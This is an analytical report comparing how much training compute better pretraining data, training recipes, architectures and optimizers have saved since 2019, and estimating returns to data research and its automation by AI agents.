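Between 2019 and 2025, better data saved more compute in small training runs than all the public improvements in training recipes. The best evidence is an experiment by Patel and Han, who measured a 12-fold saving from data and a 3.7-fold saving from recipes. But their runs were too small to show some of the largest gains from recipes. At the scale of DCLM's larger runs, the two savings look about equal. Over a longer period that includes the invention of the Transformer, architecture saved far more compute than data did.

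### Seven recipes and seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. The recipes differ in their optimizers, learning rate schedules, methods of encoding word order, and normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

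Patel and Han trained one model for each of the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To measure compute savings, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs for each point on a curve. At each budget they tried several model sizes and chose the best balance between parameters and tokens. All runs used GPT-2's tokenizer. They scored the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

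| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both, if the two savings multiplied | 44× | 1.9× |
| Both, as measured | about 15× | 1.57× |

Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Savings multiply, so counting doublings is a fairer comparison. A 12-fold saving is about 3.6 doublings and a 3.7-fold saving is about 1.9, so data accounts for about two thirds of the doublings. Data's yearly rate is close to the 1.5x that DCLM's scores imply for the period from C4 to DCLM-Baseline.

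### Why the two savings don't multiply

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from better recipes and better datasets are mostly independent, so a better recipe helps about equally with any dataset. They base this on the grid of 49 scores, where a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset to the overall average explains 88% of the variation.

If the gains were also independent in compute, they would multiply to 44x. The measured joint saving of 1.57x a year compounds to only about 15x over six years. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because even the low ends of Patel and Han's ranges for the separate savings multiply to 26x, while the high end for the joint saving is 20x.

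Both findings can be true, because one is about points and the other is about compute. Suppose a new recipe adds 4 points, new data adds 8, and the two together add 12. If every curve rises by 2 points per doubling of compute, the savings are 4x, 16x and 64x, and the combined saving is exactly the product of the other two. But if the curve for the new recipe and data together rises by 3 points per doubling, 12 points equal only four doublings, or 16x, which is no more than the data saved alone. This explanation is plausible because newer datasets did have steeper curves in DCLM's results.

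Because of the shortfall, data's share depends on which change comes first, but it is at least half in either order. If both separate savings are measured from the 2019 recipe and dataset, switching to the 2025 data first saves 12x and the new recipe then adds another 1.25x, so data would account for about 90% of the doublings. Switching the recipe first saves 3.7x and leaves about 4x for the data, or roughly half of the doublings.

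### Odd results and missing gains

One exception to the general trend is that The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks. OLMES consists mainly of questions in ordinary English, while much of The Pile is specialized text. The Pile's greater size was also no advantage in such short runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in OpenWebText.

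The other odd result is for NeoX, a recipe from EleutherAI. It beat GPT-2's recipe at the smaller budgets but scored lower at 10¹⁹ FLOP. NeoX still had the lower held-out loss on FineWeb-Edu, so benchmark noise may have caused the reversal. For both NeoX and The Pile, Patel and Han had to extend the curves beyond their measurements to estimate a saving.

Patel and Han also did only limited tuning of the recipes. They tested learning rates at five combinations of model size and data, then used a formula to set the rate for the other runs. For OLMo 2, they used the values its developers published for small models. They kept the batch size the same in every run. They expect the true uncertainty in the recipe savings to exceed their error bars.

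Small runs also can't show some of the main benefits of newer recipes. Patel and Han argue that much research on models has served to make larger runs possible. Some changes keep training stable in large models, and others let the model handle long documents or run efficiently on thousands of chips. In a small run that was already stable, such a change may save no compute. The shared tokenizer excluded any gain from better tokenizers, and none of the seven recipes tested the benefit of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Some data gains are missing too, including those from synthetic text and material written by paid experts.

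### The case for architecture

Gundlach and colleagues studied a longer period and found that architecture contributed far more. They tried to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better software reduced the compute needed to reach a given held-out loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues first removed individual improvements from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it then needed.

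| Improvement | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Choice of learning rate schedule | less than 1.05× |

These savings overlap, much as Patel and Han's do. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, gives 21.7x, but all the changes together saved only 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a recipe suit each other, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original setting. They then included published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, datasets and tokenizers, which brought the total to about 76x and left a factor of about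 290 unexplained.

Most of the remaining gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The larger was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. In the scaling experiments, the part of the loss that training can reduce fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers. This small difference in exponents produces a large saving over many orders of magnitude of compute. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the trend implies that an early Transformer needed 352 times less compute than an LSTM.

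The other change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens. The Kaplan scaling rule, from 2020, put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla rule corrected this by increasing parameters and tokens about equally. The correction saves another 3.7x in compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. All the other changes in the total, including mixture of experts, together save 2.6x.

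The product is about 3,360x, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it when measured in doublings. The original estimate is 6.5 times as large as this product. Gundlach and colleagues presented an earlier version of the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. That version accounted for 6,930x, which left a gap of about 3x.

### Why the gap doesn't measure data

Gundlach and colleagues list data as only one possible cause of this gap, along with tokenizers, many small innovations and errors in their extrapolation. Those errors could be large, so the gap is not a reliable upper limit on what better data contributed. When they made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the explained total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The gap could therefore be as large as 45x or disappear. Anson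 Ho, who wrote about the paper for Epoch AI, also points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude and that the trend might change over that range.

A bigger problem is that an estimate based on loss can miss most of what a quality filter achieves. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that better training data does little to improve predictions of a fixed body of text, though it can greatly improve benchmark scores. Training on FineWeb-Edu, for example, improved models' answers to science questions but worsened their predictions of ordinary web pages. The 22,000x gain that Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain comes from held-out loss. They also trained and tested all their models on C4, so they could not have detected a gain from better data.

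Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from data at no more than 3x and consider even that highly uncertain, so they leave it out of their main total. Their study ends in 2023, before the largest increase in DCLM's comparison. The best compute saving over C4 was then only 2.1x, which is consistent with their 3x limit.

The two experiments also have different starting points. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so their result excludes the most important architectural change, the switch to the Transformer. They also gave every recipe a good balance between parameters and tokens, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla correction. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction would have made almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP anyway, because the original and corrected rules nearly agree at that scale.

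### A comparison at a larger scale

The Chinchilla correction does matter at DCLM's scale. In a rough comparison at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute used for DCLM's 6.9-billion-parameter C4 run, the formula gives a correction of about 2.9x. Multiplying this by 2.6x for the other changes after the first Transformers gives a total recipe saving of about 7.5x.

| Source of the saving | Period | Saving at about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
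|---|---|---|
| Recipes, starting from an early Transformer | 2017 to 2023 | 7.5× |
| Data, from C4 to DCLM-Baseline | 2019 to 2024 | 6.1× |

Recipes therefore look slightly ahead, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty. The recipe figure assumes that developers would otherwise have followed the 2020 scaling rule, and Gundlach and colleagues note that it is unclear how many did. The figure also includes a factor of 2 for mixture of experts that they took from other papers, and it is based on loss, while the data figure is based on CORE. Adding the uncertain further saving from Nemotron-CC would raise the data figure to about 20x and put data ahead, but the recipe figure leaves out everything after 2023.

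### Arguments from existing models

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued for the importance of data before Patel and Han ran their experiment. Millidge's main example is Qwen 3, which performs far better than Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes most of the difference to a larger dataset better suited to the tasks people care about. Millidge proposed testing this by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute, and predicted that most of the gain would come from the data. Patel and Han's grid is a small-scale version of that test, and its results support the prediction.

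The comparison of Qwen 3 with Llama 2 is weaker evidence, because a larger dataset also means more training compute. Millidge also cites the revenue of the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI. Each earns around a billion dollars a year, much of it from AI developers, who would be unlikely to pay so much for data that made no difference. But developers mainly buy expert-written material and training tasks from these companies, so their spending is weak evidence for the value of filtered web text.

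Ho finds Millidge's point about synthetic data and distillation the most convincing. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with 3% of its training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so it shows how little compute a developer needs to copy an existing ability rather than reach a new one.

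Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced a combined compute saving of less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. This includes 2x to 3x from mixture of experts, less than 1.5x from the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and about 2x from changes they did not study. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and presents these numbers as guesses.

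As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2's CORE score and costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might consist of:

- 6x from cheaper hardware
- 5x from better learning algorithms
- 2.5x from more efficient use of the hardware
- 8x from better data, since nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu instead of WebText

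Byrnes chose the four parts to fit the measured total, and other splits would fit equally well. The 8x for data is plausible next to Patel and Han's 12x, but it looks high next to DCLM's results. Nanochat's training takes about as many H100 hours as DCLM's smallest standard run, and at that scale DCLM-Baseline reduced the compute needed by 3.1x relative to C4. FineWeb-Edu did somewhat better than DCLM-Baseline at that scale, but probably not enough to reach 8x unless GPT-2's data was also clearly worse than C4.

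One reader of Byrnes's post objected that recent Chinese models use more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as ways to store less information about earlier tokens. The reader also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 to reach the same HellaSwag score, with no obvious difference in method to explain the gap. Byrnes replied that data could be the reason. Gopher's private dataset contained 2.1 TB of books, about 20 times as much book text as The Pile, on which the two open families were trained. Without a controlled experiment, we can't tell whether the gap came from data or methods.

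Another reader questioned the distinction between data and algorithmic progress. Synthetic text comes from a better generation procedure, so the reader would count its benefits as algorithmic progress. The same argument could apply to quality classifiers. When comparing research fields, it makes more sense to count both as data work, since they change the text a model trains on but not the training recipe.

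### Canon layers

A large recent experiment allows a more direct comparison between one architectural improvement and the choice of dataset. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested Canon layers, which give each token information from its immediate neighbors. A Transformer normally does this through attention, which can draw on information from anywhere in the text. A Canon layer instead adds a weighted sum of the representations of the current token and the three before it. Adding Canon layers increases the number of parameters by less than 0.2%.

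The experiment used models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on at least a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ. It tested each version of the Transformer at two well-chosen learning rates. Canon layers raised the average score on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens, a compute saving of about 1.4x. The saving did not shrink as the models grew. The extra layers slow each training step by about 13% in a simple implementation and by 2% to 3% in an optimized one.

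Allen-Zhu notes that the choice of dataset makes a larger difference. In Su and colleagues' comparison, switching from FineWeb-Edu to Nemotron-CC-HQ raised the ten-task average by 6.9 points, to 60.1. Allen-Zhu's ordinary Transformer scored about 62.6 with the same data and token budget as NVIDIA's best model, and adding Canon layers raised the score to about 63.6.

| Change | Gain on the ten-task average |
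|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu to Nemotron-CC-HQ | 6.9 |
| NVIDIA's setup to Allen-Zhu's, same dataset | about 2.5 |
| Adding Canon layers | about 1.0 |

The earlier estimate of Nemotron-CC's saving equated 3.8 points with a factor of 4.2 in compute. At that rate, Canon's one-point gain is equivalent to about 1.5x, close to the 1.4x that Allen-Zhu measured from the training curves, which gives the conversion some support. The 2.5-point gain from a different training setup is equivalent to about 2.6x, so careful tuning may matter more than a new kind of layer.

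The comparison is still somewhat unfair to architecture, because Canon layers are a single idea, while Nemotron-CC-HQ combines new classifiers, a new text extractor and rephrasing. Three or four architecture improvements as good as Canon layers would match the estimated 3.2x saving from replacing DCLM-Baseline with Nemotron-CC-HQ, if the savings from each improvement multiplied.

Canon layers also show how a small experiment can miss a real gain. In earlier tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the layers' effect was generally smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Those tests used nearly 80 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Allen-Zhu cannot tell whether the additional tokens or the better dataset made the gain visible later. If it was the dataset, data research deserves some credit for the progress in architecture.

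### Optimizers

Many papers claim that a new optimizer can halve the compute for pretraining. The standard optimizer, AdamW, scales each parameter's adjustment separately, using that parameter's recent gradients. Muon, its best-known rival, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and makes the adjustment about equally strong in every direction.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, then compared them in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The models had 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The best alternatives, including Muon, cut compute by a factor of up to 1.4 for the smallest models but only about 1.1 for the largest.

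Much of the advantage claimed for other optimizers came from comparing them with poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Patel and Han's entire recipe gain was less than two doublings, so their limited tuning could have a large effect on the result.

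The advantage did not shrink in every test. *Muon* (2025), a paper on using the optimizer with newer architectures, reports that Muon needs 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute and that the saving grows slightly with model size. Its experiments reused AdamW's settings for Muon, and Wen and colleagues found that this can make a comparison unfair. Semenov and colleagues found that two refinements of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mainly because Semenov and colleagues used much smaller batches, where reducing noise matters more.

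A later method may preserve more of the gain. In modern Transformers, the overall size of a weight matrix has little effect on the output, so what matters is how far each training step turns the matrix in a new direction. Weight decay controls this turning only indirectly, by limiting the matrix's size. Hyperball, which Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, introduced, controls it directly:

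new W = R · N(W − ηR · N(u)).

Here W is the weight matrix, R is its fixed size, u is the adjustment from AdamW or Muon, η is the learning rate, and N rescales a matrix to size 1. With 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball needed 20% to 30% fewer tokens than AdamW, while ordinary Muon needed about 10% fewer. The advantage grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model also finished with a loss 0.04 lower than with AdamW, but this result is less certain because the team set the training options for both runs by hand.

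The saving also depends on what a developer measures. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison where both processed the same amount of data, but AdamW reached good results on language in less wall-clock time. The basic version of Muon spent over half of the training time on the optimizer's calculations, though better implementations can bring the extra time below 10%. An optimizer's advantage in pretraining loss may also disappear in later stages of training. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. Larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter.

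Across the controlled tests, the best recent optimizers saved about 1.1x to 1.4x in compute over a well-tuned AdamW. DCLM's fastText classifier alone saved about 2.8x in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. These savings don't show whether optimizer research gave a worse return, because they don't measure how much work went into the optimizers or the data.

### Total software progress

Other researchers estimate the combined effect of data and recipes from the scores of released models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and assumed that a model's capability is

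capability = k log(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, since these share a recipe and dataset. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

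a year. The result depends heavily on the choice of family. The Llama 2 models imply about 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20x.

Epoch AI's collection of estimates also includes work by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, both from 2025. The ranges below are defined differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
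| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho's overall guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining, small runs | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

Even the lowest central estimate from released models, 3x a year, compounds to 729x over six years, about 50 times Patel and Han's 15x. Some of that difference probably comes from improvements their experiment excluded, such as synthetic data, better tokenizers and changes that help only in large runs.

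But the higher estimates may also be wrong, because they generally assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, it's hard to separate the benefit of their methods from that of their compute statistically. Parker Whitfill calculated that true growth could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

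Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline when an innovation helps more at larger scales. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so if developers switched to Transformers once and then only trained larger models, efficiency measured against an LSTM would keep rising every year without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

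None of these totals separates data from recipes, because the term b in Ho and colleagues' formula includes both. However, Ho observes that models improved considerably in the year to early 2026 although training compute grew little. Architectures that work better at larger scales can't explain an improvement at a nearly constant scale, so Ho considers better data a more likely cause.

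## Are the returns to data research steeper or flatter?

Between 2019 and 2025, data research saved more compute than recipe research in small training runs, but the effort spent on it may also have grown more. Nobody has measured the two efforts separately, so we can't tell from public evidence which gave the better return. If both efforts grew equally fast, the return to data research was almost twice as high. If data effort grew about 80-fold while recipe effort grew tenfold, the returns were equal.

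### How the growth of effort changes the answer

The return to research, r, compares the gain in efficiency with the growth in cumulative effort, which is all the work researchers have done on a subject so far:

r = ln(efficiency gain) / ln(growth in cumulative effort).

In the experiment that combined seven recipes with seven datasets, six years of progress in data gave a 12x saving, and progress in recipes gave 3.7x. The table shows the returns these gains imply if effort grew by different amounts over the same period.

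| Growth in cumulative effort | r for data (12× gain) | r for recipes (3.7× gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.26 | 1.19 |
| 10-fold | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| 30-fold | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 100-fold | 0.54 | 0.28 |

If both efforts grew tenfold, r is 1.08 for data and 0.57 for recipes. Only data passes 1, the threshold above which self-automating research would accelerate. But if data effort grew 100-fold while recipe effort grew tenfold, r for data falls to 0.54, slightly below recipes. Recipes gave the better return if data effort went through more than 1.9 times as many doublings as recipe effort.

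Research effort has plausibly grown faster for data than for network architectures and optimizers. By 2019, researchers had worked on architectures and optimizers for decades, but few had studied how to clean web text for language models. Adding the same number of researchers to each area would therefore have increased the effort on data by a larger proportion.

The comparison also depends on how the two gains overlap. If we attribute the full 3.7x to recipes, only about 4x of the joint saving is left for data. With tenfold growth in effort, data's r is then 0.60, close to the 0.57 for recipes.

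### What public data research has cost

DCLM has the most complete public account of its compute use. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments and estimate that all their training runs took about 1.2 million H100 hours. They tracked 859,000 of these hours, and think the rest went to things like failed runs. Models with 6.9 billion parameters took 83% of the tracked hours, and models with 1.4 billion took most of the remainder.

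At roughly $3 per GPU hour, about the rate for nanochat's training run, DCLM's experiments would cost $3.6 million and FineWeb's, which took 80,000 hours, would cost $240,000. The DCLM paper has 59 authors, compared with 8 for FineWeb and 9 for Nemotron-CC, but author counts don't measure how long each person worked on a project.

Companies spend far more on data, with Epoch AI reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. But that includes simulated tasks for later stages of training, and the companies don't publish the resulting datasets. Dividing the gains from public web datasets by this spending would therefore give a misleading estimate of returns, because the spending was for different work.

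Recipe research seems to have no comparable account. Its gains come from many separate papers, most of which test one change, and nobody has counted the ideas that failed.

### A rough estimate from the public datasets

Even these incomplete figures show how much the estimate of r depends on the measure of effort. DCLM's scores imply a 6.1x compute saving from C4 to DCLM-Baseline. The estimates of r below are this report's own and use two measures of the effort behind that saving.

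The first measure is the number of authors. C4's paper has 9, The Pile's 12, RefinedWeb's 9, Dolma's 36, FineWeb's 8 and DCLM's 59. If we count each author once per paper, the cumulative total grew from 9 to 133, or about 15-fold.

The second is the compute used in experiments. Each of C4's tests trained a 220-million-parameter model on about 34 billion tokens, which takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. DCLM's 1.2 million hours amount to about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed of its standard 6.9-billion-parameter run. If all data experiments up to and including C4 used 100 times as much compute as one of those tests, DCLM alone increased the total about 400-fold.

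| Measure of effort | Growth from C4 to DCLM | r |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the six papers | 15-fold | 0.7 |
| The same, plus 21 people who worked on data before C4 | 5-fold | 1.1 |
| Compute used in experiments | 400-fold | 0.3 |

The second row shows how sensitive r is to the starting point. Adding 21 earlier researchers hardly changes the final total but more than triples the initial one, which pushes r above 1. The true number of earlier researchers could be higher or lower than 21. C4's paper has nine authors, but most of them may have worked on the language model it introduced rather than on the dataset.

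Measuring by compute probably understates the return. Chips became cheaper over the period, so 400 times the compute cost less than 400 times as much. Many of DCLM's runs were also much larger than necessary to compare datasets.

Author counts don't work as a measure of research effort for the step from DCLM-Baseline to Nemotron-CC. Nemotron-CC's nine authors raise the total from 133 to 142, and its estimated saving of 3.2x over DCLM-Baseline would imply an r of about 18. The count leaves out everyone who built the language models that graded and rewrote the text. FineWeb-Edu has the same problem, because Meta had already paid to develop the Llama model that graded its pages.

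### Which costs belong in the compute saving?

Making a dataset takes compute both for experiments to find a good method and for applying that method to the full body of text. *It's All Training* (2026) gives a rare breakdown for SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset. SYNTH took 16,044 H100 hours in total, of which only 6,145 went into producing the final text and the rest went to exploratory development.

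The research effort used to calculate r should include the resources spent on development. Those spent on producing the dataset should instead be counted when calculating the compute-equivalent gain, because anyone who wants the better model must either produce the dataset or use one that someone else has produced.

Production costs are small for most filters but not for rephrasing. Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to write more than 1.8 trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC. At two operations per parameter per token, the writing took

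2 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²² FLOP.

That is close to the 4.8 × 10²² FLOP needed to train one of the 8-billion-parameter test models on a trillion tokens. But the rewriting model also had to read the original pages. It read about 451 billion tokens of good text once for each of five prompts and 403 billion tokens of poor text once, or about 2.7 trillion tokens in total. This added about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the rewriting took more than twice the compute of a test run.

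Let C be the compute for one training run, P the cost of producing the dataset and k the number of runs that share it. Then

net gain = gain × C / (C + P/k).

Producing the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC-HQ took only about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Counting all of that compute toward a single test run would lower the estimated saving over DCLM-Baseline from 3.2x to 2.2x. Spreading it over ten such runs would lower the saving only to 3.1x.

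The compute used for rephrasing matters even less for large models. NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC. Rephrasing text for the complete dataset took about 15% as much compute as that training run. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, trained on the same number of tokens, the figure would be 0.3%.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute used for rewriting as part of the training budget. The rewriter, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, takes about 6.8 billion operations to read a token and write a replacement. Training a 200-million-parameter model on that token takes only 1.2 billion operations, so rewriting takes more than five times as much compute as training. For a 22-billion-parameter model, rewriting takes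 about 5% as much compute as training.

Roberts and colleagues trained models on mixtures of FineWeb-Edu and rewritten text, using budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and on FineWeb-Edu alone with up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They then fitted a formula to predict the best mixture for larger budgets. The best share of rewritten text for predicting general web text rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to a predicted 32% at 10²² FLOP. They checked this by training 22-billion-parameter models with four different shares, and 32% did best, with a prediction error of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for original text alone. Rewriting at that share takes less than 2% of the compute budget, so the improvement is well worth the compute.

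*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) shows the same trend with another method. Creating the synthetic text, including extra training for the generator, took 26.7% of total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The generator stayed about the same size while the model trained on its text grew.

These calculations all leave out the compute used to pretrain the rewriter, which for SmolLM2 was about 10²³ FLOP, ten times the largest budget that Roberts and colleagues tested. Leaving it out is reasonable for a developer who can download the rewriter for free, but a developer trying to build the world's most capable model has no stronger model whose outputs it could train on.

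Research can also reduce the compute needed to produce a dataset. Niklaus and colleagues generated FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100 hours, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. REWIRE used a 70-billion-parameter model and needed roughly 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens, so FinePhrase's method produced about 30 times as many tokens per GPU-hour. A compute-equivalent gain that excludes production compute does not reflect this improvement.

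### Published estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for several kinds of software. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) used the results to ask whether automated AI research would accelerate.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
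| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data because the ratings of chess programs record progress in detail, but even there Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence that research effort caused the gains. They also warn that the simple formula above, which divides one growth rate by another, probably overstated the return for chess substantially.

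Eth and Davidson suggest that r for AI software is about 1 to 4. They start from the computer vision estimate and argue that improvements after pretraining could double it, and that new abilities that efficiency measures miss could double it again. They stress that the estimate is highly uncertain in both directions. A later model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relies heavily on the same estimates, so it is not independent support.

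Ho and Whitfill give two estimates for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. One measures effort by the number of published papers on language processing. Its central value is higher than the one for computer vision, and its range is very wide.

The other uses OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Ho and Whitfill estimate that its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. They give compute two thirds of the weight, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending. These figures imply an r of about 0.96. r would be 2.0 with the 10x annual improvement that Ho later proposed as a best guess.

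None of these estimates separates data from algorithms. Eth and Davidson define software as almost everything except hardware, including better training data. Estimates of efficiency gains for language models compare released models that differ in both data and training recipe. Paper counts also combine the two, since papers on web filters and optimizers can fall under the same subject heading. The programs Erdil and colleagues studied for chess, linear programming and logic problems don't learn from large datasets, so their returns are weak evidence about data research.

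Ho and Whitfill call for experiments to measure how much software progress comes from data. The comparison of seven recipes with seven datasets is one such experiment, but it measured only the gains, and calculating r also requires a record of the effort that produced them.

### Could AI systems automate data research?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. These researchers could propose a filter, train a small model on the filtered data, check its scores and try again.

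DCLM's results suggest that small models may be enough to compare datasets. Across ten datasets, scores from 1.4-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with scores from 6.9-billion-parameter models, and each run took 240 H100 hours instead of 3,700. Even the smallest models, at 26 hours a run, gave a correlation of 0.84. Improvements to the training recipe seem harder to test with small models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

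Testing rewriting takes more compute than testing filtering, because researchers must generate new text for every variant. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, generating the text took from 8 GPU-days to more than 15 GPU-months, depending on the model and prompt. But the combinations that took less compute usually did as well or better.

AI agents have already automated part of this work. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested coding agents that could inspect a collection of data, write a selection method, submit it for a fixed training run and revise it. Agents with no special help matched strong published methods within ten attempts. However, the agents mostly adjusted their earlier ideas instead of trying new kinds of method, even when they could consult research papers.

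The results improved when the researchers required each attempt to build on a published method. The agent then devised a method that beat strong published methods while using a tenth of the data. This test used images with instructions rather than pretraining text, but *AutoData* (2026) applies the same cycle of proposing, testing and revising to pretraining data.

These results support Greenblatt's argument about improving known methods. They are weaker evidence that agents would have invented quality classifiers or rephrasing, the kind of new methods that produced the largest savings in the public series.

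More capable AI researchers might not need fewer experiments either. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge whether 499 web pages would make good training data. Three people judged each page, and all three agreed on only 281 pages. The filter that agreed most often with the majority works by asking a language model whether a page is helpful. It produced worse models than several fastText classifiers that agreed with people less often. If expert judgment can't identify good data, researchers have to train models to find out, and the number of available chips limits how many they can train.

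Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter if automation adds researchers but no chips. If compute accounts for two thirds of research output, the return that decides whether progress accelerates is only a third of r. Even the r of 1.08 for data, from the case where effort grew tenfold, would shrink to 0.36. Data research may depend less on compute than OpenAI's research as a whole, since FineWeb's experiments might have cost less than its eight authors' pay. But if compute's share were only one third, the figure would still be 0.72.

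### Does better data need more hardware?

The size of the final training run is a separate bottleneck, because some architectural improvements show their full benefit only in large runs. In the Epoch AI article, Ho argues that existing estimates of r attribute too much progress to research effort, when some of it came from larger runs. Ho thinks this problem may apply less to progress from better data.

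Ho and Whitfill had earlier written that a large role for data might make a self-accelerating software boom less likely. They added that this might not hold because AI systems could improve data themselves by checking it, filtering it and generating more varied problems. The disagreement is therefore partly about where better data comes from. More AI researchers would help less if it has to come from people or the web than if AI systems could produce it.

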